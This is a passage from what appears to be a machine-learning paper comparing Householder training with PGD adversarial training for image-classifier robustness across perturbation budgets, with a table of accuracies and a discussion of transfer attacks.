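| Relative ℓ2 budget | Standard | Householder training | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmodified) | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
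| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.050 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.100 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Householder training matched 3-step PGD training up to a budget of 0.02 and 40-step PGD training up to 0.012, but did worse at larger budgets. These matches mean little because the standard network is also robust to such small perturbations. At 0.012, the accuracies of the standard and Householder-trained networks differ by only 0.10 percentage points, or about ten of the 10,000 test images.

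The larger budgets are more informative. At a budget of 0.1, Householder training raised accuracy by 17 points and 40-step training raised it by 22, so penalising the effects of seven corrections per image gave about three quarters of the benefit of 40-step training. The proportion was similar at 0.15. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, Householder training raised accuracy from 25.00% to 70.05% and 40-step training raised it to 88.67%, so the proportion was about 71%.

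AutoAttack can change every pixel, and its fooling rate fell, so the protection must extend beyond attacks confined to the seven directions. At these budgets, equally effective new directions cannot have fully replaced the old ones, or the rate would not have fallen. Training against a few fixed directions would probably not have given the same protection, because the attacker could have avoided them.

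It is less clear whether the training removed the sensitive directions or only shrank their effect. The effects of the ReLU corrections on the class scores became about a hundred times smaller. This is not clear evidence of removal, because the training penalises these effects directly and their size also depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores. Johnson and Rim had tested removing the seven directions from perturbations, but they did not repeat this test on the trained network.

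At a budget of 0.075, perturbations computed for the standard network lowered its accuracy by about 11 points, but they lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about 1 point. New perturbations computed for the trained network lowered its accuracy by 4.6 points, and those computed for a second network with the same kind of training lowered it by about 2.3 points. The two trained networks may therefore share some weaknesses that the standard network lacks, which would mean that training partly replaced the old weaknesses with new ones. Shrinking could also explain why the old perturbations had little effect, since they may have been too short to fool the trained network.
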